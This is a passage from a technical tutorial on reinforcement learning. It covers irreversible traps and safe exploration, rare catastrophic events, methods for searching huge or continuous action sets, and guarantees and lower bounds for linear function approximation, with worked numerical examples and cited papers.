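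Bartlett and Tewari define several versions of the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. In an *ergodic* problem, the agent can get from any state to any other under any fixed policy. In a *communicating* problem, some policy leads from any state to any other, though an agent following a bad policy may get stuck. A *weakly communicating* problem may also contain states that every policy eventually leaves for good. They point out that regret guarantees are impossible for problems in general unless one changes the definition of success.

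In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) use "ergodic" for what Bartlett and Tewari call communicating, so a reader can't tell from the word alone what a theorem assumes. They complain that researchers present the assumption as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. For instance, a robot helicopter cannot recover by itself after a crash.

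Even where the assumption holds, it doesn't limit how long recovery takes. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, 2019) proves a regret bound of about T^(2/3) over T steps for a version of Q-learning in weakly communicating problems. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, but the bound is also multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in value between the best and worst states. If recovering from a bad state takes a million steps, that factor can be around a million, and the bound then far exceeds the most that any agent could lose in that time.

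**Regret measured from the present state.** Some guarantees compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. If the agent chooses b in World 1, its ordinary regret over T steps is T. Its regret measured from its current state is zero after the first step, because no agent could do better in the trap. Cohen and colleagues write that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". This measure can show that an agent learns from its experience, but not that it avoids disaster.

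In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) restrict exploration to state-action pairs that the agent already knows to be safe, and test the method on a rover exploring an unknown map. Moldovan and Abbeel require that the agent can return home with at least a chosen probability whenever an operator recalls it.

They show that a choice can be unsafe even when a way back certainly exists. In one of their examples, the agent considers two worlds equally likely. It can return from state B in both, but by different routes. Going to B is unsafe because the agent doesn't know which route to take. They also show that a list of forbidden actions isn't enough in general, since a safe policy and an unsafe one can use the same action in the same state.

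Moldovan and Abbeel stress that the agent must be able to learn about state-action pairs before it visits them. A plain table can't do this, so the designer has to add a connection between entries, such as a rule that nearby slopes are about equally steep. The agent's safety then depends on how accurate that rule is. The agent can also get outside knowledge by asking a mentor.

### When the average life is not a typical one

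Even an agent that knows all the probabilities can ruin itself if it maximises the wrong average. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "ergodic" to rewards instead of states. Informally, a reward process is ergodic if the average over one endless run equals the average over many separate runs at a single moment. Q-values are averages over many separate runs.

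Their introductory example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where the robot has a 1% chance of being destroyed by somebody on each trip. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually. It has a 37% chance of lasting 100 trips and about a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000.

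The trouble in this example comes from looking only one trip ahead. If we include the deliveries that a destroyed robot can no longer make, the expected total from n direct trips is 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), compared with 80n for the safe route. The safe route has the higher total from the 23rd trip onwards, so a Q-learner that discounts future rewards little enough would prefer it. But if each trip counts as one decision, any discount factor below about 0.92 makes the direct route look better, even with a perfect table.

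Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem in their other example. A player starts with 100 and bets on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the stake and tails takes away 40%. A player who stakes everything gains 5% per round on average. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but the player loses money in three of the four.

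The gap widens with time. After 100 rounds the mean is about 13,000, while the median player has about 0.52 left. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and about 1% have reached the mean. A few very large fortunes account for most of the mean.

Baumann and colleagues report that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also loses money at this game, though less than a player who stakes everything. Switching to the long-run average reward, which drops discounting, doesn't help by itself because it still averages over many separate runs.

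One solution is to reward the agent for changes in the logarithm of its wealth. This turns gains and losses that multiply into numbers that add, so the expected reward matches the growth of a typical single life. In this game, the best stake is a quarter of the player's wealth, and a typical player's wealth then grows by about 0.6% per round. Staking more than half makes a typical player poorer over time. Baumann and colleagues describe three methods for learning such behaviour without knowing the rules of the game in advance, but they note that researchers have tested these methods only in fairly simple environments, such as a simulated lunar lander.

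Whether the ordinary average is the wrong objective depends on who bears the loss. A company with thousands of cheap robots may sensibly accept losing 1% of them per trip if it can replace them, but the owner of a single robot can't spread the risk. Changing the objective also adds no information about the world, so a robot that gives proper weight to its own destruction still has to learn which route goes through the crowd.

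### Situations that never recur exactly

An agent that answers customers' emails is like the driver who never meets the same junction twice. If each state is the full text of an email, the agent correctly updates one table entry after each reply but almost never uses that entry again.

A short trial run can reveal the problem. The number of states the agent visited exactly once, divided by the total number of steps, is the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next state will be new. The estimate works well if visits are roughly independent. If 9,200 of the first 10,000 steps were in states visited only once, the agent will meet a new state about 92% of the time, and the table will have no information for those decisions.

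Resets help only if they bring back the same situation. A simulator can recreate it exactly, but in the real world a second attempt usually begins somewhere slightly different. The designer can merge states by dropping details, such as the customer's name, so that the agent returns to the same table entry more often. But if a dropped detail affects what happens next, the merged states no longer meet the conditions of the 1992 theorem.

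*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that have earlier experience but must complete a new task in a single attempt without help. Algorithms designed for repeated episodes often struggled to recover once they reached an unfamiliar state. In many such cases the agent can still recover, but it hasn't learned how from its earlier training. The paper's method steers the agent back towards situations like those it has already experienced, and methods of this type were 20–60% more successful.

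### Rare events that decide the average

A frequently updated entry can also be badly wrong. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 on almost every trial but a loss of 100,000 once in 10,000 trials. Its true average is about −9. An agent that tries it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing the loss, and in that case its table shows a reward of 1. If the alternative gives 0, the agent will keep choosing the worse action.

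This problem can arise even when nothing is irreversible. The loss might be a sum the owner can easily afford, and the agent might return to the same state every day. The agent still needs far more trials than one would expect from the steady rewards. After 1,000 trials without the loss, it could still plausibly happen up to 3 times in 1,000, which would cost 300 per trial on average.

Driving is a harder case because serious crashes are rare and catastrophic. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) estimates that evaluating the safety of a self-driving car on ordinary roads would take hundreds of millions of miles. An earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), puts the average distance per death at about 10⁸ miles for a vehicle as safe as a human driver. One car driving nonstop at 30 miles an hour would need about 380 years to cover that distance.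 As a car gets safer, it also has fewer crashes to learn from.

Liu and Feng show that neural networks have a similar problem. Training adjusts a network using an average over many examples. If only one example in a million is relevant, then under certain simplifying assumptions, the variance of this average is at least a million times larger than it would be with only the relevant examples. They warn that the relevant examples include near misses as well as crashes. The agent needs near misses to see what successful avoidance looks like.

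Seeing the event once may not be enough either, because Q-learning passes information back one step at a time. *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (2021) proves that when some transitions are rare, the table can remain far from the true values over certain finite periods. Replaying stored experience passes the information back faster, but it can't add an event the agent has never recorded.

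Two methods spare the agent from having to wait for a rare event, but both require someone to have thought of the event beforehand. *FIRE* (2022), which deals with failures in networks of small servers near their users, makes rare failures more frequent in training than in reality and gives each one less weight to compensate. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima and Kaisers, 2019) builds the possibility of a rare event into the update, so the agent can prepare for something it has never observed.

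Rare events are sometimes much easier to predict than their frequency suggests. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) covers events that a system reaches through a series of ordinary steps. Suppose a machine fails after passing through six stages of wear, and it has a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each stage before a repair. A new machine then fails once in a million attempts on average. Estimating this probability to within about 23% by counting failures takes around 19 million attempts. Observing 1,000 machines at each stage and multiplying the six estimated probabilities gives about the same accuracy from 6,000 observations.

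Bootstrapping uses the same structure. Cheng and Weare analyse a method that solves for all the state values together. In their examples, the number of observed steps needed grows exponentially with the number of states for direct averaging, but only polynomially for their method.

This result applies only to predicting what happens under a fixed policy, not to finding the best policy. It also assumes that the observations start from every relevant state, including the late stages of wear, which a new machine would almost never reach by itself. And it helps little when an event has no intermediate steps to learn from, such as a child running into the road with no earlier sign that the agent can observe.

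### Many mistakes can be undone

Traps may be uncommon. A robot that takes a wrong turn can turn round, a shop that sets a bad price can change it tomorrow, and a program that loses a game can start another. It would be a mistake to reject Q-learning for such tasks just because a different task might contain a trap, such as a stairwell.

Leike makes the objection precise by comparing two agents. One behaves as badly as possible for some time and then switches to the best policy, while the other follows the best policy throughout. An environment is *recoverable* if the difference in their expected future value shrinks to zero as the switch happens later. In such an environment, with suitable discounting, an agent whose expected value approaches the optimum has regret that grows more slowly than time.

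Recoverability depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose correcting a mistake takes ten steps without reward. That loss is negligible over a life of a million steps, but with γ fixed at 0.9, a ten-step delay always removes about 65% of the value of whatever follows. Leike notes that a fixed discount factor therefore makes recoverability a very strong requirement, and his result is more useful when the agent's horizon grows over time.

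People often make mistakes recoverable by choosing where to practise a dangerous skill. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a beginner with a radio-controlled helicopter who lifts it just off the ground and immediately puts it down again. At that height, switching off the motor is a safe way to land, but doing so at 50 metres would destroy the helicopter.

But an agent may fail to recover even where recovery is possible. Sharma and colleagues tested several algorithms with few or no resets, including some designed for those conditions, and found that they often got stuck in one part of the environment. Even a task in which almost every decision is harmless can contain a fatal one, and the survival calculation shows that an agent that explores at random for long enough will probably make it.

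### Questions for sorting decisions

1. After the worst available action, can the agent get back to the reward it could have had without outside help? If it can't, or if recovery would take longer than the agent will operate, treat the decision as a possible trap.

2. If a person can repair the damage, how many times will they do so? That number limits how many serious mistakes the agent can make, and the experience it gathers between them has to meet the budget from the first check.

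3. How often does the agent return to exactly the same state? If the Good–Turing estimate from a trial run is high, a plain table won't work for that task, however harmless the mistakes are.

4. What is the largest loss that the agent hasn't yet seen? Multiply its size by 3/n, where n is the number of uneventful trials. If the result is larger than the apparent advantage of the best action, the table can't yet show which action is better.

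5. Does one agent bear all the losses, and do they reduce what it can earn later? If so, check what happens in a typical single life as well as the average over many.

The answers can differ within one task. If the seven-joint arm drops a plastic cup within reach, it can pick the cup up and try again. If it pushes the cup out of reach, it cannot recover unless somebody brings the cup back. If the cups are never in quite the same positions, the arm will rarely use the same table entry twice. And if one unusual movement in 100,000 burns out a motor, the arm may practice successfully for several weeks without any sign of the danger.

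## Making a huge action set searchable

A large action set slows Q-learning in two ways. The agent needs trials of each action, and it must find the largest Q-value in a state, both to choose an action and to calculate the target of every update. Fourati, Aggarwal and Alouini (2024) point out in *Stochastic Q-learning for Large Discrete Action Spaces* that the computation needed to find this maximum grows in proportion to the number of actions.

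A table can avoid most of that work. An update changes only one entry, so a program can keep each state's entries in order and look up the largest almost immediately. But most methods for huge action sets use a neural network to calculate a Q-value from a state and an action. One update can change all the network's outputs, so the program has to recalculate them to find the maximum. With a million actions, it has to run the network a million times for each decision and another million for each update.

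Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, measured how scoring fewer items affects training speed on a simulated recommender system with 13,138 items. Training ran at 1.5 steps a second when the program scored every item and at 23 steps a second when it scored 1% of them.

### Taking the maximum over a sample

The simplest way to save computing time is to score only some of the actions. Fourati and colleagues score a random sample of about log n of the n actions, plus a few that the agent recently chose as best. They prove that a tabular version converges and report near-optimal returns in much less time on several control tasks.

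With a million actions, a sample of 20 has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of including the best one. But it has an 88% chance of including at least one of the best 10%, and the memory of recent choices keeps a good action available once the agent has found it. The method therefore suits problems with many good actions. It doesn't reduce the number of trials, so it doesn't help with the ten-digit door code.

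Reducing the number of trials requires an assumption about how the actions relate to one another. Each method below relies on a different assumption and can fail if it is false.

### Grids that start coarse

If the actions are settings on a scale, such as how far to open a valve, the agent can begin with a few widely spaced settings and add finer ones later. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Growing Q-Networks*, on simulated control tasks with up to 38 action dimensions (separate settings to choose at each step). They note that policies using only the extreme settings do surprisingly well on standard tasks, and that coarse grids often help exploration. This may be partly because random choices between full left and full right push a machine harder than random choices from a fine grid. Robots usually need the finer settings eventually, because smooth movements cause less wear.

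*Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) tests adding new settings only where the estimated values are high, on eight simulated tasks with 2 to 12 action dimensions. The method starts with three settings per dimension, the two extremes and the centre. It then adds neighbours of any setting whose average Q-value exceeds 85% of the best one's, up to a total of nine, and removes settings with low values.

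The method had the highest average return on four of the eight tasks, but growing the grid selectively wasn't the reason. The values of the nine settings typically differed by 0.5% to 2.9%, so every setting passed the 85% threshold, and the grid grew from three settings to seven and then nine in every run. Adding neighbours everywhere gave the same return in 19 of 20 runs, and the average return changed by at most 1.1% when the method never removed a setting.

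Starting with only three settings seemed to help. With all nine available from the beginning, the average return fell from 927 to 818 on a task with a four-legged walker and from 713 to 684 on a running task. The drop came from three bad runs out of ten. On two other tasks the averages hardly changed. No experiment kept three settings throughout, so it's unclear whether adding more later helped.

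Another kind of grid becomes finer during each decision. Nooranbakht and colleagues describe a method that divides the range into five intervals, chooses one, and repeats this twice within the chosen interval. It can reach 125 settings by scoring only 15 options, but later choices can't correct a wrong first choice.

All these grids work only if some coarse setting earns a reward worth learning from. If the only good settings lie in a narrow peak between the coarse ones, the agent has no information about where to refine. Two warning signs are that all the coarse settings give the same poor reward and that values jump sharply when the grid becomes finer.

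### One choice per joint

Even on a coarse grid, d joints with k settings each have k^d joint actions. The agent can avoid comparing them all if it gives each joint its own value function and averages the results:

Q(s,a) = [ Q₁(s,a₁) + Q₂(s,a₂) + … + Q_d(s,a_d) ] / d

The average is largest when each term is largest, so the agent can choose the best setting for each joint separately. With d joints and k settings per joint, it then compares k·d numbers instead of k^d. For seven joints with ten settings each, that is 70 instead of ten million. For the 12-dimensional walker with nine settings per dimension, it is 108 instead of 282 billion.

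Each trial is also more useful, because a joint action tests one setting of every joint. With d joints, k settings per joint and even exploration, each setting appears in 1/k of the trials, while each full combination appears in only 1/k^d of them.

The method is exact only if the joints contribute to the total independently. Suppose a shoulder and an elbow together move a gripper past a post. The gripper can pass on either side, but it hits the post if the joints turn in opposite directions.

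| | Elbow left | Elbow right | Shoulder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoulder left** | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| **Shoulder right** | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| **Elbow's average** | 5 | 5.5 | |

If the agent tries all four combinations equally often, left looks better for the shoulder and right for the elbow. The best-fitting sum predicts 6.25 for that combination, more than for any other, but its true value is 2. The sum predicts only 5.75 for the combination worth 10.

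More learning may correct this error, because the averages shift once one joint settles on a direction. However, the agent can then get stuck with both joints turning right, for a reward of 9. Changing either joint alone lowers the reward, so the agent would have to change both at once to discover the reward of 10.

Such conflicts don't seem to ruin the method on standard control tasks. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) uses separate values for each joint, considers only the extreme settings, and matches leading methods that use a separate policy network. It treats the joints as cooperating agents and explains how the state can help them coordinate. For example, if the state shows that the elbow is already turning left, the shoulder's values can reflect that.

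Nooranbakht and colleagues got much worse results from a version with three fixed settings. It scored 172 on a running task where their own method scored 788. They used the published settings without further tuning and didn't investigate the difference, so this is weak evidence against the earlier result.

To test the assumption, a designer can take two settings for each of two joints and try all four combinations from the same state. In the example, turning the shoulder left instead of right gains 10 if the elbow turns left but loses 7 if the elbow turns right. When the better setting for one joint depends on the other joint's setting, adding separate values for each joint can mislead the agent.

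One solution is to treat two closely linked joints as a single joint with k² settings. Another is to choose the settings in sequence, so that the elbow's setting can depend on the shoulder's. Fourati and colleagues point out that this turns one decision into d decisions, which makes the task longer.

### A short list of representative actions

Sometimes the same action set serves many related tasks. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (Zhou and Mannor, 2025) gives the example of a pharmacy that can't stock every drug. Drugs with similar compositions have similar effects, so a small stock can contain something nearly ideal for most patients.

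Their algorithm draws K environments at random from the family, solves each one using the full action set, and records the best action in every state. The agent then uses only the recorded actions in later environments. These almost always include actions that are commonly needed, but may leave out ones that are rarely needed. If a group of similar actions is the right choice in 10% of environments, the chance of missing it in 20 draws is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For a group needed in 1% of environments, the chance is 82%.

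The researchers tested the algorithm on a cart that must balance a pole, with the pole's length and mass and the strength of gravity varying between environments. They divided the force on the cart into 501 levels and the cart's situation into 125 states, giving 62,625 state-action pairs. With K = 20, the reduced table has at most 2,500 pairs. Over 30 repetitions for each K from 3 to 20, agents with the short list earned nearly the same reward as agents with all 501 forces, and they trained faster and more consistently.

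This comparison doesn't count the work of first solving K environments with the full action set. The algorithm reduces the total work only if there are enough later environments to make up for this. The comparison also omits 20 evenly spaced forces, which might have done just as well on such a smooth problem.

The short list fails if the actions are unrelated and each is equally likely to be the best. With a million actions, a list of 20 has at most a 20-in-a-million chance of containing the best one. A designer can check for this problem by solving a few extra environments and comparing the best action in each with the best one on the list for that environment. If the action from the list is often much worse, the list is too short or the environments have too little in common.

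### Actions as points in space

An *embedding* represents each action as a list of numbers, so the program can measure the distance between any two actions. If nearby actions have similar values, the agent can search for a good region instead of a particular action.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues search a huge action set in three steps. A neural network called the *actor* looks at the state and proposes a point, which usually doesn't match any real action. The program finds the k real actions nearest to that point. A second network estimates their Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

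The right k depends on how well distance predicts value. On a pole-balancing task with a million possible forces, the single nearest action was enough to learn a good policy, while scoring 5,000 neighbours made training too slow to finish. On the recommender system with 13,138 items, taking only the nearest item failed completely, because neighbouring items could have very different values. Scoring 5% or 10% of the items worked about as well as scoring them all.

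The benefit of scoring more neighbours shrinks quickly. If each neighbour independently has a 50% chance of being bad, the chance that ten are all bad is below 1 in 1,000.

Even with the embedding, the agent still needed to explore well. In the recommender tests, the simulator supplied a list of likely good items, and the agent made its random choices from that list. When the agent instead explored all items evenly, it still learned, but in the larger tasks it typically reached only half the performance.

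The program also has to store every action's position, which is impossible for the largest sets. In *Breaking the Grid*, Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026) found that methods that store such a list ran out of memory at 10¹⁰ actions. Their method generates neighbours only when it needs them, by making a small random change to each coordinate of the proposed point. It usually scores between 10 and 100 candidates, and training moves the actor's proposals towards those with high values. A step took 3.3 milliseconds with 5⁵ actions and 3.2 milliseconds with 50⁵⁰.

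Hoppe and colleagues tested learning with up to 10³⁶ actions. In mazes, their method beat an earlier one, which changes one coordinate at a time, by up to 66%. The larger versions of their tasks took only two to four times as many episodes to learn as the smaller ones. But these action sets were highly structured. In the maze, for example, an action is a choice of which actuators to switch on, and many combinations move the agent in almost the same direction.

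Their proof that each update improves the policy assumes that Q-values change smoothly with distance. The method also did well on a film recommendation task without this property, but the researchers describe that as an experimental result, not a guaranteed one.

Distance is useless for unrelated actions such as the door codes. A designer can test an embedding by trying pairs of actions from the same state. If neighbouring actions differ in reward as much as randomly chosen pairs do, the embedding gives the agent no useful information.

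### Ruling actions out

A designer often knows that certain actions can't work. A chess program needs to consider only legal moves, and a player of a text game gains nothing by typing an ungrammatical command such as "lamp the under seven".

Templates such as "put ___ in ___" allow only commands with a sensible form. With a vocabulary of 700 words, 200 templates with two blanks each produce 200 × 700² = 98 million commands, compared with 700⁴, or about 240 billion, four-word strings. If the blanks accept only the names of ten objects in the room, 20,000 commands remain.

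The program has to remove the excluded actions from the maximum in the update target as well as from the agent's choices. Suppose every entry in the table starts at 10 and the maximum still includes one impossible action. The agent never tries that action, so its entry stays at 10, and the update can keep using that value as if the agent could obtain it.

An agent can also learn which actions to exclude. Fourati and colleagues describe a method that trains a second network to recognise useless actions, but this network needs a signal from the environment, such as a message that a command was invalid. They also describe agents that start with a restricted set of actions and gradually get more. This works only if the agent can learn something useful from the restricted set.

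Wrongly excluded actions are hard to notice because the agent collects no data about actions it never takes. Where mistakes are harmless, the agent can occasionally try an excluded action. If it tries 300 at random and finds none useful, probably fewer than 1% of the excluded actions are useful. But if a million actions were excluded, that could still mean up to 10,000 useful ones, and one of them could be the best action available.

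### Choosing among skills

A *skill* is a sequence of actions that the agent selects as a unit, such as "walk to the door". Skills reduce the number of decisions and let the agent travel further before it makes another random choice.

The accuracy term from the first check gives a rough estimate of the benefit. With γ = 0.99 and skills that last 20 steps, the effective horizon falls from 100 single steps to about 5.5 decisions. Once we account for the larger reward per decision, the agent needs about 17 times fewer steps for the same accuracy if the number of state-action pairs stays the same. The benefit therefore disappears if there are more than about 17 times as many skills as original actions.

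Allowing every possible sequence goes far beyond that limit. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built a 50-by-50 grid with puddles to avoid, where the agent could move only right or down. They made it plan 20 moves at a time, which gave 2²⁰, or about a million, possible plans. A plain table would not have benefited from this, but their method treated each plan as a point in space and found a nearly optimal policy.

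The agent even learned faster with long plans than with single moves. The researchers suggest that this was because the agent saw only a small area around itself, so many squares looked the same to it. The task was also easier because many plans were equally good and nothing moved at random.

Skills work less well when the agent needs to react partway through. A robot that has committed to 20 steps forward can't stop for a person who appears at step 5 unless the skill includes a stopping rule. A designer can test for this problem by letting the agent reconsider in the middle of each skill. If it often chooses a different action, the skills are too long.

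### Finding the maximum when actions are continuous

Even if the network's estimates are good, the program can't list every action in a continuous range to find one that maximises Q. There are three main ways to find such an action without listing them all.

The first is to sample candidates. In the cross-entropy method, the program scores a batch of random actions, fits a bell curve to the best of them, draws a new batch from that curve and repeats. This needs no extra network, but each decision takes several rounds of scoring. It also becomes inefficient when actions have many dimensions. If a good action must lie within a particular tenth of the range for each of seven joints, only one random sample in ten million qualifies.

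An actor network is faster, because it proposes an action in a single calculation. Training repeatedly adjusts the actor in whatever direction raises the estimated Q-value, so the actor can settle on an action that scores higher than similar actions but lower than a very different one. Training can also be unstable, because the actor and the Q-network depend on each other.

The third option is to give the Q-function a shape whose maximum is easy to find. A quadratic function has a single peak, which a formula can locate, but it can't represent two separate good actions. Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, use a more flexible shape. For each state, a network produces N *control points*, which are actions a₁ to a_N, with estimated values q₁ to q_N. The value of any other action is a weighted average:

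Q(s,a) = Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / ( |a − aᵢ|² + c(q_max − qᵢ) )

Here q_max is the largest estimated value, and c controls the smoothing. Control points closer to the action have more weight. For example, if opening a valve to 20% has a value of 5 and opening it to 70% has a value of 8, then without smoothing, opening it to 45% has a value of 6.5. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no action can have a value above q_max. The program therefore finds the maximum by comparing the N estimated values.

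Korkmaz and colleagues compared this method with TD3, a widely used actor method, and NAF, a quadratic method. They ran each method ten times on standard simulated robots and on restricted versions in which many actions have no effect. The restrictions create gaps between good actions, where an actor can get stuck.

| Average return | Actor (TD3) | Quadratic (NAF) | Control points |
|---|---|---|---|
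| Hopper | 3,113 | 501 | 3,206 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,985 | 3,532 | 9,469 |
| Ant | 5,168 | −18 | 3,698 |
| Inverted pendulum, restricted | 783 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Hopper, restricted | 1,407 | 462 | 1,974 |
| HalfCheetah, restricted | 2,277 | 4,867 | 4,358 |

The actor did as well as control points or better on most of the standard tasks, and clearly better on Ant. Control points did better on all three restricted tasks, though the results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of more than 1,100 for both methods on the restricted Hopper.

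The control points need to cover the range of actions. Removing the part of training that spreads them out lowered the average return on a two-legged walking task from 290 to −68. In such runs the points tended to gather at the edges of the range, which a designer can check for directly.

### Which method to choose

| What the designer knows | Method | Sign that it won't work |
|---|---|---|
| Some actions are impossible or pointless | Exclusion or templates | Occasional checks find useful actions among the excluded ones |
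| Actions are settings on a scale | Coarse grid, refined later | All the coarse settings give the same poor reward |
| Each action combines several settings | Separate values, added up | The best setting for one part depends on another |
| Many related tasks share the same actions | Short list of representatives | New tasks keep needing actions that aren't on the list |
| Similar actions have similar values | Embedding and nearest neighbours | Neighbours differ as much as random pairs |
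| Certain sequences are often useful | Skills | The agent often prefers to change course partway through |

Excluding actions first makes sense because it leaves fewer for every other method to handle. The methods also combine well. For example, Nooranbakht and colleagues use a coarse grid for each joint and add up the joints' values.

For continuous actions with one or two dimensions, a grid is the easiest method to build and check. With more dimensions, separate values for each joint are a good first choice if the joints pass the four-combination test. If they don't, an actor is a reasonable default, and control points are worth trying when parts of the range have no effect or the actor settles on different actions in different runs.

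If none of the conditions in the first column holds, the actions are like the keypad codes, and rearranging them can't help. The agent then needs either about one trial per action or outside information.

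## Replacing the table with a function that generalises

*Function approximation* replaces the table with a formula or neural network, so one trial changes the estimates for many state-action pairs, including pairs the agent has never tried. This is one way to supply outside information, because whoever chooses the formula or network decides which pairs count as similar. If that choice is wrong, one trial can make many estimates less accurate.

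### One trial, many estimates

Suppose an agent in a single state chooses how far to open a valve, from x = 0 (closed) to x = 1 (fully open). The formula describes each action by two *features*, the constant 1 and the opening x. The estimate is a weighted sum of them:

Q(x) = w₁ + w₂x

After each trial, the agent moves each weight in proportion to the error and to the weight's own feature:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × (target − Q(x)) × featureᵢ

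Both weights start at zero, and α is 0.5. The agent opens the valve to 40% and receives a reward of 5, so w₁ rises to 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 2.5 and w₂ to 0.5 × 5 × 0.4 = 1. The estimate for 40% is now 2.9. The estimate for 41%, which the agent has never tried, is 2.91, and that is probably a good guess.

But the estimate for a fully open valve has risen to 3.5, the highest of all, so a greedy agent opens the valve fully next. Suppose this floods the tank and gives a reward of −10.

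| Opening | True reward | Estimate after the trial at 40% | Estimate after the trial at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.5 | −4.25 |
| 40% | 5 | 2.9 | −6.55 |
| 100% | −10 | 3.5 | −10 |

The second trial corrects the estimate for 100% but ruins the one for 40%, and the agent now prefers to keep the valve closed. More trials can't fix this completely, because the three true rewards don't lie on a straight line. A third feature, x², would let the formula fit all three.

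With a table that starts at zero, a greedy agent would have stayed at 40% and never flooded the tank. But generalisation can also prevent accidents. If the agent had worked upwards and found poor rewards at 70% and 80%, a suitable formula would have lowered its estimate for 100% before the agent tried it.

### When linear features are enough

In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) give conditions under which generalisation provably works. Every state-action pair has a known list of d features, φ(s,a). The reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in these features:

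- The reward is φ(s,a)·θ, where θ is an unknown list of d weights. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.)
- The probability of moving to state s′ is φ(s,a)·μ(s′), where μ(s′) is an unknown list of d numbers for each next state.

This is true, for example, if every action is a blend of d basic ones. An action that is 70% the first and 30% the second has the same effect as the first with probability 0.7 and the same effect as the second with probability 0.3. The agent has to learn only what the d basic actions do, however many blends there are. A table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair.

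The algorithm runs in episodes of H steps. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step, using least squares to fit the weights to Q-learning's usual targets over all its past transitions. It then adds a bonus for state-action pairs whose features it has rarely tried, and acts greedily.

Jin and colleagues prove that with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret after T steps is very probably at most about √(d³H³T), ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. With d = 10 and H = 10, it falls below T, the most the agent could lose, after about a million steps. In the tabular case, no algorithm can guarantee regret below about √(H²SAT), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With a billion state-action pairs and the same H, that limit falls below T only after about 100 billion steps.

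The computation still grows with the number of actions, because each target takes a maximum over all of them. The guarantee also requires the linear model to be very accurate. If the true rewards and probabilities differ from it by up to ζ, the regret bound grows by about ζdHT. With d = H = 10, an error of 0.001 adds about 0.1 per step to the bound, and an error of 0.01 adds about 1, which leaves no guarantee.

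### When only the best Q-values are linear

A designer might hope that a weaker condition is enough, in which the optimal Q-values are exactly linear in d known features but the transitions are unrestricted. The agent still has only d weights to find.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that planning can remain intractable even when the optimal action-value function is linear in known features. A planner that can query a simulator about any state-action pair may still need exponentially many queries in the number of features d or the horizon H, whichever gives the smaller number, to find good actions reliably.

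A space with many dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. In the proof, each action's features point in one of these directions, and the unknown weights point in the direction of one secret action. That action therefore has a higher value than the others, which are all nearly equal. Rewards are random only at the last step, where the secret action's advantage is exponentially small, so the noise hides it. The problem is like the keypad, even though its optimal Q-values are perfectly linear.

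That proof needs exponentially many actions. In *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021) show that far fewer are enough. Let m be the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2). With at least m actions, the number of queries can grow exponentially in m. For d = 10,000 and H = 100, m is only 10.

This theorem rules out a general method that scales polynomially in d and H regardless of the number of actions. Because it describes growth, it doesn't show that every problem of that size is hopeless. With m = 10, for example, 2^m is only about a thousand.

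It also rules out getting around the problem by choosing each action one binary digit at a time. Each step then has only two options, but the new steps need features of their own, and no general method can keep the number of those features small.

The problem is easier when the number of actions A is small and fixed. The 2021 paper gives a method whose complexity is polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where δ is the allowed loss. For linear best Q-values, the proof requires deterministic transitions. With d = H = 10 and δ = 0.1, (dH/δ)^A is 10⁶ for two actions and 10³⁰ for ten.

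### Why both results hold

The agent observes a reward and a next state but never the best Q-value, so it builds its target from estimates that are still wrong.

If the transitions are linear in the features, the average of any function of the next state is also linear in them. The average target is therefore linear even when the next step's estimates are wrong, so a fit to the state-action pairs the agent has tried also holds for pairs it hasn't tried. If only the optimal Q-values are linear, the average target is guaranteed to be linear only once the next step's estimates are right. Until then, it can have almost any shape, and a good fit to the tried pairs may be useless elsewhere.

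The large action set doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because the planner could find the weights with only polynomially many queries if the simulator returned the optimal Q-value of any state-action pair the planner queried.

A designer can test for linear transitions. Choose several facts about the next state, such as whether the battery is low, and check on fresh data whether a linear formula in the features predicts how often each one is true. If it fails for any of them, the theorem of Jin and colleagues doesn't apply. The two papers on lower bounds also list other structures that help:

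| What is linear in the features | Further conditions | Is a polynomial number of queries enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | None | Yes |
| Q-values of every policy | A simulator is available | Yes |
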